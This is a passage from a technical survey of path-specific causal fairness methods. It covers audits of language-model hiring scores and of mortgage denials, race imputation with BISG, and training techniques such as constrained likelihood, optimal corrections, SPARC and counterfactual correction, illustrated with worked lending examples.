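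A photo carries information about sex and race that the recorded mediators do not. Adding a photo noticeably increased the direct effect in 8 of 20 comparisons. For construction labourers, the direct effect of being male on InternVL2-8B's scores rose from 0.14 to 7.36 points. This effect counts as direct only because the photo is not among the recorded mediators, but an employer can avoid the increase by leaving photos out.

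### What 120 sets of intervals imply

A 95 percent confidence interval excludes zero about one time in twenty even when there is no effect. Yu and colleagues calculated 600 intervals, five for each of the 120 cases, and reported no correction for the number of tests. If all 80 direct effects had been zero and the estimates unbiased, about four of the intervals for those effects would have excluded zero by chance. Chance could therefore explain some of the 49 that did, but not all of them.

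The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. For 80 tests the intervals would have to be about 1.75 times as wide, and for 120 tests about 1.8 times. Applying this to the published intervals gives approximate counts of the results that would remain:

| Pattern | Cases reported | Cases remaining after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect, no photo | 49 of 80 | 30 |
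| Direct and indirect effects cancel | 6 of 120 | 4 |
| Effect through qualifications only | 6 of 120 | 5 |
| Effect through names and addresses only | 6 of 120 | 2 |
| Effects through both | 53 of 120 | 31 |

The finding that both indirect routes often matter is reasonably well supported. The evidence for models discriminating through proxies alone is much weaker. The correction deals only with chance, so the 30 remaining direct effects could still result from grouping.

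Most of the direct effects are also small. In 32 of the 49 cases they are less than one point on the 100-point scale, and they have no consistent direction. Of the 26 direct effects of sex, 15 favour men and 11 favour women. Whether a one-point difference loses anyone an interview depends on how many applicants score close to the employer's cut-off, which cannot be inferred from average scores.

### Paired names and newer models

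The models in *PopResume* are no longer current, and an audit of one generation is a poor guide to the next. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026, giving each one 24,024 pairs of applications for real job postings. The applications in each pair differed only in the applicant's name, which was distinctively Black in one and distinctively white in the other. The model had to answer yes or no to whether the applicant should get a phone interview.

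| Model | Released | Callback rate for white names minus rate for Black names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 points (not significant) |

*PopResume* also covers GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B. No model released in 2024 or later significantly favoured white names, and GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant gap by race or gender. Gao and colleagues report that two of the smaller gaps lose significance under a Bonferroni correction for 14 models.

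The average gap understates how often a name mattered. Swapping the name changed Llama-3.1-8B's answer in 3,643 pairs, or 15 percent, but most of these changes offset one another in the average. An applicant who lost an interview because of a name has a complaint even if another applicant gained an interview.

A paired test runs the same application twice, so it needs no model of the mediators and no assumption about hidden confounders, but it measures only the effect of the name. In *PopResume*, being white instead of non-white changed Llama-3.1-8B's average score for accountants by −1.35 points through names and addresses, +2.42 through qualifications and −0.42 directly, for a total of +0.66. An employer who relied on a paired test might expect such a system to favour Black applicants, even though white applicants scored higher overall.

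### Mortgage denials in New York

Outsiders can rarely run a lender's software, so they usually have to work from past decisions. Rajamanickam (2026), in *Decomposing Discrimination*, used 89,465 applications for conventional home-purchase mortgages in New York State in 2022. Lenders denied 17.0 percent of the Black applicants and 9.5 percent of the white ones. The mediators were debt-to-income ratio, loan-to-value ratio, income and credit score.

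Rajamanickam used a subsample of 30,000 applications to estimate effects based on random draws of the mediators. The direct effect of being Black was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from 0.1 to 3.6, and the indirect effect was 6.1 points. The study's reasoning does not support Rajamanickam's claim that 1.9 points is a conservative lower bound on direct discrimination.

The main problem is in the proof that the data identify the effects. With C for the recorded confounders, it relies on

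E[Y(a, m) | C] = E[Y(a, m) | A = a, C] = E[Y | A = a, M = m, C]

The first step assumes that no hidden confounder links race and denial. The second step replaces all applicants of race a with those who actually have the mediator values m. This is valid only if no hidden cause affects both the mediators and denial, but Rajamanickam's causal graph includes such causes, such as inherited wealth and wage discrimination by employers. Random draws remove the need for the cross-world assumption, but the assumption of no hidden common cause is still needed. In the earlier lending example, family wealth was such a cause, and it made a direct effect of −4 points look like −1.

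The argument for a lower bound has a separate gap, because it assumes that people's own baseline finances tend to be worse than the random draws, although both have the same distribution under the study's assumptions.

The credit scores are another weakness, because the public file does not contain them. Rajamanickam inferred approved applicants' scores from their interest rates, and the other applicants' scores from the lender's stated reason for denial. The inferred scores therefore depend partly on the lender's decision, although a mediator is supposed to come before it.

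A hypothetical lender has 100 white and 100 Black applicants with identical credit histories. It denies 10 of the white applicants and 20 of the Black ones purely because of race, and gives poor credit as the reason for half the denials in each group. An auditor who infers low credit scores from those reasons will assign them to five white applicants and ten Black ones, all of whom the lender denied. Among the remaining applicants, the denial rate is 5 in 95 for white applicants and 10 in 90 for Black ones. The mediation formula gives a direct effect of 5.6 percentage points and an indirect effect of 4.4, although the whole ten-point gap is direct discrimination.

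Rajamanickam describes the mistakes in the inferred scores as classical measurement error, which would probably make the estimated indirect effect too small. In the example, the mistakes depend on the decision, so they make the estimate too large.

The study also adjusts for the income and minority share of each applicant's neighbourhood. On average, the Black applicants' neighbourhoods were 58 percent minority and the white applicants' 27 percent. If race affects where people live, adjusting for minority share removes from the estimate any penalty for living in a mostly Black area, and an audit for redlining should measure that penalty. Rajamanickam acknowledges that these variables may partly be mediators.

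Even if the design were sound, the direct effect would be uncertain. Its E-value is 1.68, and the E-value for the lower end of the interval is only about 1.1, so a very weak confounder could make the interval include zero. The breakdown by mediator, which attributes 2.4 points to debt ratios and 1.6 to credit scores, is even less reliable, because Rajamanickam multiplied regression coefficients and then scaled the products to add up to 6.1. The records show a raw gap of 7.5 points and large differences in the applicants' finances, but not how much of the gap those differences explain.

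### Auditing with imputed race

Mortgage lenders have to collect and report applicants' race, but US law generally bars other lenders from asking for it. Auditors then impute race, which means estimating it from other information. The usual method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), calculates the probability that someone with surname s in area g belongs to group r:

P(r | s, g) ∝ P(r | s) × P(g | r)

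The first factor is the share of people with that surname who belong to the group, and the second is the share of the group that lives in the area. A variant adds first names. Regulators relied on imputed race in a series of car-loan cases that began with Ally Bank in 2013, and Colorado has considered using it in its draft rules for testing insurers.

In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) checked the variant against the self-reported race of about 1.85 million North Carolina voters. They assigned each voter the average car-insurance premium for a standard driver of the same sex and age group in the same ZIP code, then compared the racial gaps in premiums calculated using self-reported race with those calculated using imputed race.

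| How much more Black voters pay than white voters | Self-reported race | Imputed race |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | $2.66 a month | $3.42 a month |
| Adjusted for age, sex and the ZIP code's income, poverty and unemployment | $1.74 a month | $2.27 a month |

Imputation affects the gap in two ways. First, it mixes the groups, since 22 percent of the people it labelled Black were white, and it labelled 32 percent of Black voters white. If these errors were otherwise unrelated to premiums, the people labelled Black would pay $2.08 more than the average white voter and the people labelled white would pay $0.37 more, so the gap would shrink to $1.71. Xin and colleagues prove that mixing must reduce the variation between groups if, for every pair of groups, equal numbers of people are mislabelled in each direction. Here the numbers were unequal, since 140,000 Black voters were labelled white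 and only 82,000 white voters were labelled Black, but mixing alone still narrowed the gap.

The mistakes are related to premiums, however, because the method uses addresses. It tends to give people the label of the largest group in their area, so a white person in a mostly Black ZIP code is more likely to be labelled Black. Comparing the labelled groups is therefore partly a comparison of neighbourhoods, and premiums also vary by neighbourhood. In these data, that more than offset the effect of mixing the groups for Black voters, so the gap grew. For Asian voters it did not, and the unadjusted gap fell from $2.04 to $1.77. An auditor without self-reported race would not know whether the estimated gap was too large or too small.

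Path-specific analysis adds a further difficulty when address is one of the mediators. To estimate the direct effect of race, the auditor compares people from different groups who live in the same place. Within a single ZIP code, people are labelled Black or white only on the basis of their surnames, so the estimate becomes a comparison between surnames. The path through address starts from the same label, which the auditor calculated partly from the address.

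Xin and colleagues recommend treating audits with imputed race as a diagnostic tool, not a definitive measure of discrimination. They also suggest that a trusted third party could hold people's self-reported race and run the tests without disclosing it to the company. If neither that nor surveying a sample of applicants is possible, an auditor can report the range of gaps consistent with the imputed probabilities.

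### Questions to ask of an audit

A reader can use these questions to judge a path-specific audit:

1. Could the auditor run the system? If so, the auditor should have changed one input at a time on the same cases and compared the results with the estimated effects.
2. Which inputs does the system use that the auditor did not record? The audit should list them, because the direct effect includes any influence of the attribute through them.
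3. How did the auditor learn each person's race or sex? For imputed race, the error rate in each neighbourhood matters more than the overall rate.
4. Did every mediator exist before the decision? An auditor should not reconstruct one from the decision, the price or the stated reason.
5. Do the results change with finer categories? A direct effect that shrinks as the categories get finer probably runs through the mediators.
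6. Does the formula remain valid in the auditor's own graph? Every hidden cause in the graph needs checking against the assumptions behind the estimate.
7. How many people support the comparison? If only a handful in one group have the other group's typical mediator values, the estimate depends on how the system treated that handful.
8. How many effects did the auditor test, and how many decisions would they change? An effect can be statistically clear and still too small to alter anyone's result.
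9. Has the auditor tried the method on a system with a known bias? An estimator that finds a direct effect where there is none will do the same in a real audit.
10. Which version of the system did the auditor test, and when? A new model, prompt or cut-off calls for a new audit.

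## Training a predictor with selected paths blocked

Suppose the lender with known equations fails an audit and trains a new model on its past scores. A model that fits those scores well will reproduce the whole gap of −15.7 points. The auditor who objected to the arrows A → Y and A → R judged 8.5 of those points unfair and accepted the other 7.2, which come through income. The lender therefore wants a model with a predicted gap of −7.2 points. The calculations below assume that half the applicants belong to each group and that the error terms for income and neighbourhood each have a standard deviation of 10.

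### Dropping race, averaging it out, and going further

| Model | Points for being in group 1 | Weight on income | Weight on neighbourhood | Predicted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race included | −4 | 0.600 | 0.300 | −15.7 |
| Race dropped | 0 | 0.622 | 0.383 | −13.5 |
| Race averaged out | 0 | 0.600 | 0.300 | −11.7 |
| A → R blocked as well | +4.5 | 0.600 | 0.300 | −7.2 |

Most lenders would start by deleting race from the model and refitting it. This removes only 2.2 of the 4 points of direct discrimination. Applicants from poor neighbourhoods are more likely to belong to group 1, whose past scores were four points lower than their income and neighbourhood would explain. Without race, the model can predict those lower scores better by giving neighbourhood more weight. The weight on income rises slightly for the same reason.

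To prevent this, the lender can keep race in the model while fitting it and remove it afterwards. It scores each applicant twice, once as a member of each group, and averages the two results using the groups' shares of all applicants:

Ŷ(B, R) = Σₐ E[Y | A = a, B, R] P(A = a)

The weights on income and neighbourhood stay at 0.6 and 0.3, because race was in the model when the lender estimated them. The direct effect disappears, and the gap falls to −11.7. The lender needs records of past applicants' race but doesn't need to ask new applicants for theirs. Lindholm, Richman, Tsanakas and Wüthrich proposed this approach in 2022 for discrimination-free insurance pricing. Edström, Barros and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning*, tested a simplified version that replaces the protected attribute with its average value, which gives the same result in a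 linear model.

Averaging cannot remove the 4.5 points that come through A → R, because where people live already reflects them. To cancel them, the lender would have to add 4.5 points to the score of everyone in group 1, which would leave the gap of −7.2 that the auditor accepts. But the lender would then have to know every applicant's race and use it explicitly in the formula, which US law can treat as disparate treatment.

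### Cancelling a proxy's influence

The test for proxy discrimination described earlier, which asks whether moving someone to another postcode would change their score, can also serve as a constraint on training. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* derives it for linear models. Let P be 1 for a rich postcode and 0 for a poor one, and let X be income, which depends on both race and postcode:

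X = αA + βP + e

Ŷ = λ_P P + λ_X X

Moving an applicant from the poor postcode to the rich one changes the score by λ_P + βλ_X. The constraint sets this sum to zero, so λ_P = −βλ_X and the model becomes

Ŷ = λ_X (X − βP)

Training then fits only λ_X. In the earlier example, where living in the rich postcode adds $4,000 to a person's income, the model gives the same score to someone who earns $54,000 there and someone who earns $50,000 in the poor postcode.

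This discards real information, because the first applicant does have $4,000 more with which to repay a loan and the model cannot take that into account. The model still keeps any effect of race on income that does not pass through postcode, since the constraint applies only to postcode.

The lender also has to estimate β as a causal effect. Suppose members of group 0 earn $6,000 more than members of group 1 in the same postcode, and make up three-quarters of the rich postcode and one-quarter of the poor one. The average incomes in the two postcodes then differ by $7,000, but postcode causes only $4,000 of that difference. A lender that subtracted $7,000 would penalize people for living in the rich postcode.

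The same method can block every path except those through a legitimate mediator, but how it does so depends on whether race is an input. In the table above, income is legitimate and neighbourhood is suspect. Without race as an input, the lender can stop race from influencing the score through A → R only by giving neighbourhood a weight of zero. That also blocks A → B → R → Y, a path the auditor accepts. With race as an input, the lender can cancel the 15-point drop in group 1's neighbourhood index by giving race a weight 15 times that of neighbourhood, the 4.5 points in the table's last row.

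However, fitting the remaining weights under this constraint gives a gap of −8.9 instead of −7.2, because income is correlated with race and its weight rises from 0.60 to 0.77. Dropping both race and neighbourhood and fitting on income alone also gives −8.9. To reach −7.2, the lender has to keep the weights from the unrestricted model that included race. The paper tests neither version of its method on data, and both assume that the causal graph is known.

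### Repairing the training data

Another option is to change the training data instead of the model. Zhang, Wu and Wu proposed a method that does this. As Nabi and Shpitser describe it, the method alters the distribution of the historical data until the unfair effects are gone, but leaves the new cases the model will classify unchanged. Nabi and Shpitser object that these new cases still come from the original, unfair distribution, so removing discrimination from the training data does not guarantee that the model will treat them fairly.

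The lending example shows how this can happen. Suppose the lender raises the neighbourhood index of every past applicant in group 1 by 15 and recalculates all the scores without the four-point penalty. The gap in the repaired records is −7.2, and a model trained on them fits them perfectly with the formula 10 + 0.6B + 0.3R. But race still lowers the neighbourhood index of new applicants from group 1 by an average of 15 points. The formula therefore produces a gap of −11.7 among new applicants, which still includes the full effect through A → R.

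### Constrained likelihood

Nabi and Shpitser put the fairness requirement into the training itself. A model's likelihood is the probability it gives to the observed data, and a common way to train a model is to choose the parameters α that make the likelihood as large as possible. Their method does so subject to a limit on the unfair path-specific effect:

α̂ = argmax L(D; α) subject to ε_l ≤ g(D; α) ≤ ε_u

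Here D is the data, L is the likelihood and g is an estimate of the unfair effect. The user will tolerate effects between ε_l and ε_u. If the effect is a difference in averages, an interval around 0 allows a little discrimination in either direction. If it is an odds ratio, the interval surrounds 1. Nabi and Shpitser also suggest representing affirmative action with a lower bound that requires a positive effect.

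The solution approximates a "fair world", the distribution closest to the real one among those that satisfy the limit. The closest distribution is the one with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another.

In a linear model without interactions, limiting the direct effect means limiting the coefficient on race. Nabi and Shpitser point out that requiring this coefficient to be zero is the same as dropping race. The outcome model would therefore still have the shifted weights and the gap of −13.5 in the table. The method is more useful with flexible models or for effects along longer paths.

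### Why the prediction averages over some variables

After training, the lender has a model of the fair world, but applicants come from the real one. The constraint leaves the models of some variables unchanged, so these variables have the same distribution in both worlds, and the lender can use an applicant's actual values. For the other variables, nobody knows what values the applicant would have had in the fair world, so Nabi and Shpitser average the prediction over all possible values, weighted by how common they are in the fair world.

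Which variables they average over depends on how they estimate the unfair effect. The plug-in estimator for a direct effect uses an outcome model and a mediator model, so the constraint can change both. The prediction then uses only the attribute A and the baseline characteristics C:

E*[Y | A, C] = Σₘ E*[Y | A, m, C] P*(m | A, C)

where the asterisks indicate the fair world. An estimator that also models the attribute leaves only C.

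This can discard nearly all of the lender's information about applicants. In the approval table used earlier to compare estimators, income is the only mediator and there are no baseline characteristics. With the plug-in estimator, everyone in a group would get the same predicted chance of approval, whatever their income. With an estimator that models all three variables, every applicant would get the same prediction. Constraining fewer models would let the lender use more of each applicant's information, but the fair world would generally be further from the real one, because fewer parts of the model could change to meet the limit.

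The same approach can limit several effects at once. *Learning Optimal Fair Policies* (Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2019) discusses a child-abuse hotline whose staff decide which families to investigate. One limit covers the direct effect of a family's race on that decision. Another covers the effect of race on what happens to the child afterwards, both directly and through the decision. A fair prediction of risk would not be enough, because a biased rule for acting on it could introduce a new disparity.

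### The reoffending experiment

Nabi and Shpitser tested constrained likelihood on the Broward County defendants in the COMPAS records. Their earlier odds ratio of 2.1 described the COMPAS scores, but here they predicted whether defendants reoffended within two years. They again treated prior convictions as a legitimate mediator and the direct effect of race as unfair.

They used BART, which adds up many small regression trees and draws a large number of candidate models. They enforced the constraint by rejecting every draw that violated it. Their estimator didn't need a model of prior convictions, so under their own rule the prediction could use each defendant's actual record.

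| Model | Accuracy on new defendants |
|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 67.8% |
| Direct odds ratio limited to 0.95–1.05 | 66.4% |
| Race dropped | 64.0% |

The unconstrained model had a direct odds ratio of 1.3. Limiting this ratio to between 0.95 and 1.05 reduced accuracy by 1.4 percentage points, while dropping race reduced accuracy by 3.8 points.

The constrained model may have done better because it could still use race. The limit applies to the overall effect, so the model could raise the predicted risk of some Black defendants, lower that of others, and still have an odds ratio near 1 if the changes roughly cancelled out. Nabi and Shpitser report a single accuracy figure for each model without a margin of error, so part of the difference between 66.4 and 64.0 percent could also be due to chance.

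A simulation in the same paper shows that a constraint can appear to hold when it does not. Nabi and Shpitser simulated data with a direct effect of about 3, then limited the effect to between −0.5 and 0.5 using a plug-in estimator with a badly specified outcome model. That estimator put the constrained effect inside the limits, but an estimator that tolerates errors in the outcome model put it at 3.07. Nabi and Shpitser therefore recommend estimators that do not depend on the outcome model when the user chooses that model for its predictive accuracy.

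### Turning the unfair effect into a coefficient

Constrained likelihood is hard to compute because the unfair effect is usually a complicated function of all the model's parameters. Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser (2022), in *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models*, rewrite the outcome model so that the effect becomes one of its coefficients. For the lender and the unfair arrows A → Y and A → R, the new form is

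E[Y | A, B, R] = (0.6B + 0.3R) − (48 − 4.5A) + (58 − 8.5A)

The first bracket is what income and neighbourhood add to the applicant's score. The second is the average of that amount when race acts along the unfair arrows only, so that income averages 50 and the neighbourhood index averages 60 − 15A. The third is the average score under the same conditions. Multiplying out the brackets gives back the original equation, but the unfair effect of −8.5 now appears as a coefficient. Replacing it with zero gives

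10 + 4.5A + 0.6B + 0.3R

which is the formula in the last row of the first table. In practice, the lender would fix the coefficient at zero and fit the rest with ordinary software, so the weight on income could shift as it did under the proxy paper's constraint.

The rewriting requires a binary protected attribute, an identified effect, and a set of unfair paths that includes the direct one, but the model does not have to be linear.

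Nabi and colleagues also tackle the averaging problem. They train on past and new applicants together and treat the new applicants' outcomes as missing data. They then let the training change how much each record counts when calculating the average effect, instead of giving all of them equal weight. This brings the baseline characteristics into the constrained model, and the versions that use it can make predictions from everything known about an applicant. In simulated data with 5,000 records, it mattered far more than the rewriting:

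| Method | Direct effect | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 2.19 | 0.999 |
| Original constrained likelihood | 0.05 | 3.497 |
| Effect rewritten as a coefficient | 0.00 | 3.377 |
| Records reweighted | 0.02 | 1.166 |
| Both changes | 0.00 | 1.569 |

In another simulation, where the unfair effect included paths through a mediator, the original method's error of 2.484 fell to 1.910 with the rewriting and to 1.131 with reweighting.

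The low errors with reweighting call for some caution, because the reported effects are averages over the reweighted records. Suppose a model's direct effect is +3 for young applicants and −1 for old ones, and half the applicants are young. The average effect is +1. If reweighting cuts young applicants to a quarter of the total weight, the average becomes zero even though no one's prediction has changed. A lender that uses this method should recalculate the effect with every applicant counted equally.

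The approach also assumes that past and new applicants come from the same population. That is doubtful for a lender predicting repayment, since it knows whether people repaid only if it approved their loans. The lender would have to retrain the model for each new batch of applicants. All the tests used simulated data.

### A formula for the smallest correction

Nabi and Benkeser (2024), in *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints*, avoid constrained fitting altogether. They start with the best unconstrained predictor ψ, which can come from any machine-learning method, and use Lagrange multipliers, a standard technique for optimizing under a constraint, to find the correction that loses the least accuracy. With squared error as the measure of accuracy, the corrected prediction for a person with characteristics z is

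ψ*(z) = ψ(z) − Θ × D(z) / E[D²]

Θ is the unfair effect in the original predictions. D(z) measures how much changing the prediction for people like z would change that effect. The formula makes the largest corrections where they change the effect most.

In the approval table, the direct effect is −8.5 percentage points. With groups of equal size and no confounders, D for this effect is −2 for everyone in group 0. In group 1, D is twice the weight from the earlier weighting estimator, so it is 2.8 for high earners (2 × 1.4) and 1.2 for low earners (2 × 0.6). The average of D² is 4.32.

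| | Group 0, high income | Group 0, low income | Group 1, high income | Group 1, low income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prediction | 80% | 40% | 70% | 35% |
| D | −2 | −2 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| Correction (points) | −3.9 | −3.9 | +5.5 | +2.4 |
| Corrected prediction | 76.1% | 36.1% | 75.5% | 37.4% |

The average direct effect is now zero, but the model's predictions still depend on group. High earners in group 1 have a slightly lower predicted approval rate than high earners in group 0, and low earners in group 1 have a slightly higher one. The differences cancel when the lender averages them over group 0's incomes.

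Nabi and Benkeser also derive the mean squared change that the correction makes to the predictions. It is Θ² / E[D²], which is 0.00167 here. If the lender dropped race instead, it would predict 75.8 percent for all high earners and 36.9 percent for all low earners. This would remove the direct effect at every income, with a mean squared change of 0.00169. In this example, the optimal correction is barely more accurate than dropping race, and it still treats people differently by race. Dropping race would compare less favourably if the lender also wanted to block a path through a mediator, because it would not block that path.

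A second version of the formula, for a loss function common in classification, keeps predicted probabilities between 0 and 1. Both versions require a known graph, an identified effect, a protected attribute with two values, and enough overlap between the groups to keep D from becoming very large.

Nabi and Benkeser ran simulations with 100 to 1,600 records and repeated each one 1,000 times. When all the models had the right form, the corrected predictor approached the best accuracy possible under the constraint, and the unfair effect approached zero. When the outcome model was wrong, no version reached the best accuracy. The unfair effect still approached zero if they measured it with the plug-in estimator, but not with the weighting estimator. The combined estimator also seemed to leave some unfair effect in large samples, though this was less clear.

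To remove direct discrimination from a predictor, a lender has to measure the direct effect in that model's own predictions, which can differ from the effect in the records. This seems to contradict Nabi and Shpitser's advice to avoid relying on the outcome model, but their advice concerns estimating the effect in the records. In the earlier example, the outcome model underestimates approvals among group 1's high earners, so its predictions contain a direct effect of −15.5 points, while the effect in the records is −8.5. A lender that used the −8.5 figure would leave seven points of direct discrimination in the new model.

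### Blocking a path in medical images

These methods estimate how the mediators are distributed, which is impractical when the input is an image with thousands of pixels. Tian, He and colleagues (2026), in *SPARC*, replace that estimation with a condition that a neural network can learn to satisfy. Their graph contains a patient's sex (A), the true diagnosis (Y), the scan (X) and the predicted diagnosis (Ŷ):

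A → Y, A → X, Y → X, X → Ŷ

Sex may fairly affect the prediction through the diagnosis, since some diseases are more common in one sex. The path A → X → Ŷ is unfair, because the model would be using features of the scan that reveal the patient's sex but are unrelated to the disease. Tian and colleagues prove that this path has no effect if the scan is independent of sex among patients with the same diagnosis.

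To approximate that condition, they train two networks against each other. One adds a mask to the scan, and the other is trained to predict the patient's sex from the masked scan and the diagnosis. The masking network learns to make those predictions fail while keeping the information that the diagnostic model needs.

On two collections of chest X-rays and a lung-cancer dataset, SPARC reduced the dependence between the prediction and sex among patients with the same diagnosis by 79 to 89 percent compared with ordinary training. Accuracy fell by 0.1 to 1.2 percentage points. The chest X-ray models were weak with or without SPARC, scoring between 62 and 66 on a scale where guessing scores 50 and perfect ranking scores 100.

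Those tests measured statistical dependence, not the causal effect itself. Tian and colleagues measured the effect in simulated data, where they knew the right answer:

| Method | Direct effect (target 0) | Indirect effect (target 0.182) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.284 | 0.182 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 0.038 | 0.061 |
| SPARC | 0.027 | 0.171 |

SPARC kept nearly all of the legitimate effect, while adversarial debiasing, an older method that removes signs of the attribute without taking the diagnosis into account, lost two-thirds of it.

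SPARC assumes that the path through the label is fair. If doctors missed a disease more often in women, the recorded diagnoses would contain that error, and the method would preserve it. SPARC is therefore a poor choice for the lender, whose labels are past scores that already include the four-point penalty. The proof also assumes that no hidden cause links sex, diagnosis and scan.

### Continuous attributes such as age

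Most of the methods above compare two groups. With 50 different ages, the constraint would have to cover 1,225 pairs. Edström and colleagues instead limit slopes, meaning how fast the prediction changes as age changes slightly. A path is blocked if the product of the slopes along its arrows is zero for everyone.

Unlike the other methods, theirs also requires the prediction to respond along the allowed paths as strongly as the real outcome does. Without this requirement, a model can compensate for a blocked path by changing the weights on other variables, as happened when the lender dropped race. In one of their simulations, the true slopes were −1 for the protected attribute and 1 for each of two legitimate variables. Blocking the direct path changed the first slope to 0, but it also cut the other two to about 0.5.

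The two requirements can conflict. Edström and colleagues prove that when the direct path is unfair, a predictor can meet both only if the attribute does not change how the outcome responds to the legitimate variable. The lender that gives 0.6 points for each $1,000 of income in one group and 0.5 in the other violates an analogous condition for groups, so no formula that ignores race can match both rates.

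Their method, called fair tuning, starts with an ordinary neural network and trains it further to minimize

prediction loss + λ₁ × (slopes along blocked paths) + λ₂ × (changes in slopes along allowed paths)

where both slope terms use absolute values. The user sets λ₁ and λ₂ according to which requirement matters more. Blocking longer paths requires applying the method to each variable in turn. The user must supply the graph, and the network must be smooth enough to have well-defined slopes.

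In the linear simulations, stronger penalties improved both fairness measures. When the outcome was the product of the attribute and two other variables, the requirements conflicted, and stronger penalties reduced the slope along the blocked path but did not bring the allowed slopes closer to their true values. The simplified version of Lindholm and colleagues' method, which replaces the attribute with its average, predicted poorly in this case because the average was zero, making the product zero.

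Edström and colleagues then predicted reoffending from the COMPAS records. They treated race, sex and age as protected attributes, and prior offences and charge severity as legitimate mediators. They repeated the analysis on 1,000 resampled versions of the data. All the constrained models lost some accuracy, by similar amounts. Fair tuning with equally strong penalties preserved the legitimate slopes best but left slightly more influence along the blocked paths.

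Small slopes were not always enough for race and sex, which have only two recorded values. In that same model, switching a defendant's race or sex changed the prediction more than the slopes indicated, because a network can be nearly flat at both values and still rise or fall between them. Edström and colleagues recommend penalizing the change in prediction caused by the switch for such attributes, and penalizing slopes for continuous ones such as age.

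## Correcting each person's inputs along the unfair paths

Most of the training methods above limit only an average across people, so they can leave one person's prediction dependent on race, as the smallest correction did in the approval table. Path-specific counterfactual fairness requires that each person's score would stay the same if their race changed along the unfair paths.

### A zero average and a fair decision

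Let u stand for all of a person's background factors in the structural equations, and π for the unfair paths. Chiappa requires the decision to coincide with the one the person would have received had the attribute been different along π:

Ŷ(a′ along π, a along the rest, u) = Ŷ(a, u)

The fair paths carry the person's own value a.

An average effect of zero is a much weaker condition. Loftus and colleagues give an example, adapted here to a lender. An unrecorded factor divides applicants in half. In one half, the lender approves everyone in racial group 0 and no one in group 1. In the other half, it does the reverse. Both groups have an approval rate of 50 percent, so the average effect of race is zero, but changing any applicant's race would reverse the decision.

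Comparing people with the same recorded characteristics does not solve the problem if race affects those characteristics. In the lending example with known equations, an applicant from group 1 who earns $46,000 would have earned $56,000 in group 0. An applicant from group 0 who earns $46,000 therefore differs from the first in more than race.

Loftus and colleagues write the individual criterion with probabilities:

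P(Ŷ(a′ along π, a along the rest) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a)

This version compares the chances of each result among people with the same record x. It matches the strict version if the record determines u. If the record contains no information about u, the lender in the example passes, because an applicant's chance of approval is one-half either way. The criterion is therefore more individual when the record reveals more about the person.

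### Three steps for one applicant

Suppose an applicant from group 1 earns $46,000 and lives in a neighbourhood with an index of 45. The lender's original equations give an expected score of 10 − 4 + 0.6 × 46 + 0.3 × 45 = 47.1. The auditor objects to the arrows A → Y and A → R but accepts A → B. Chiappa's correction adapts Pearl's method for calculating counterfactuals, whose steps are called abduction, action and prediction:

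1. Infer the applicant's error terms. Group 1's average income is 40, so an income of 46 means that e_B is 6. Members of group 1 with that income have an average neighbourhood index of 40 − 15 + 0.4 × 46 = 43.4, so e_R is 1.6.
2. Change the attribute along the unfair arrows. This sets A to 0 in the equations for neighbourhood and the score, but leaves it at 1 in the equation for income.
3. Predict the score. Income stays at 46, the neighbourhood index becomes 40 + 0.4 × 46 + 1.6 = 60, and the score becomes 10 + 0.6 × 46 + 0.3 × 60 = 55.6.

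The lender has to correct the neighbourhood index because the recorded value of 45 already includes the 15 points lost through A → R. Constrained likelihood deals with this by averaging over affected variables. If it averages over both mediators and leaves the other parameters at their true values, every applicant from group 1 gets

10 + 0.6 × 40 + 0.3 × 56 = 50.8

whether they earn $20,000 or $60,000. The applicant above loses 4.8 points because the average ignores their above-average income and neighbourhood. Averaging over neighbourhood alone would cost them only half a point.

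In this linear model, the correction adds 8.5 points to the score of everyone in group 1, which makes it equivalent to the formula in the previous section that gave group 1 an extra 4.5 points. It also requires each applicant's race, so it raises the same legal problem. If the lender rewarded income unequally, as in the earlier variant, the applicant above would gain 13.1 points, and someone from group 1 who earned $30,000 would gain 11.5.

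The three steps also work when a mediator is a recanting witness. The auditor who accepts A → B → Y but rejects every path through neighbourhood needs two incomes for the same applicant. The equations give 46 for the score and 56 for working out where the applicant would have lived. The corrected index is 64 and the score is 56.8. The second income depends on the assumption that the applicant's error term would have been 6 in either group, because the records alone could not provide it.

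### Learning the equations with neural networks

If the lender estimates the equations incorrectly, the inferred error terms will contain some of the effect it wants to remove. Suppose that being in group 1 lowers the neighbourhood index by 20 for older applicants and by 10 for younger ones, but the lender estimates 15 for everyone. The extra five points that older applicants in group 1 lose will end up in their personal error terms, so the correction won't remove them and these applicants' corrected scores will be 1.5 points too low.

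One symptom of this mistake is that the inferred errors have a different distribution in each group. Chiappa therefore divides each error into a hidden variable H and leftover noise, and trains the model to make the distribution of H similar in both groups. The corrected prediction uses H but not the leftover noise.

The full method uses a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks trained together. The encoder takes a person's record, excluding the outcome, and produces a distribution of likely values for the hidden variables. The decoder predicts the record from those values and, in Chiappa's version, from the protected attribute and the recorded confounders as well, so it acts as a set of flexible structural equations. To correct a prediction, the method draws 500 sets of hidden values for the person, runs each through the decoder with the attribute changed along the unfair arrows,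 and averages the results.

During training, a penalty called the maximum mean discrepancy compares the hidden values of the two groups:

average k within group 0 + average k within group 1 − 2 × average k between the groups

Here k measures how similar two people's hidden values are. If the groups have the same distribution, people are as similar to members of the other group as to members of their own, and the expression is close to zero. A weight β sets how much the penalty counts relative to fitting the data.

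Even with a correct graph, the encoder only estimates the hidden values. *Learning Counterfactually Fair Models via Improved Generation with Neural Causal Models* (2025) uses a related kind of network and acknowledges that it cannot guarantee counterfactuals consistent with the graph, because such estimates contain errors.

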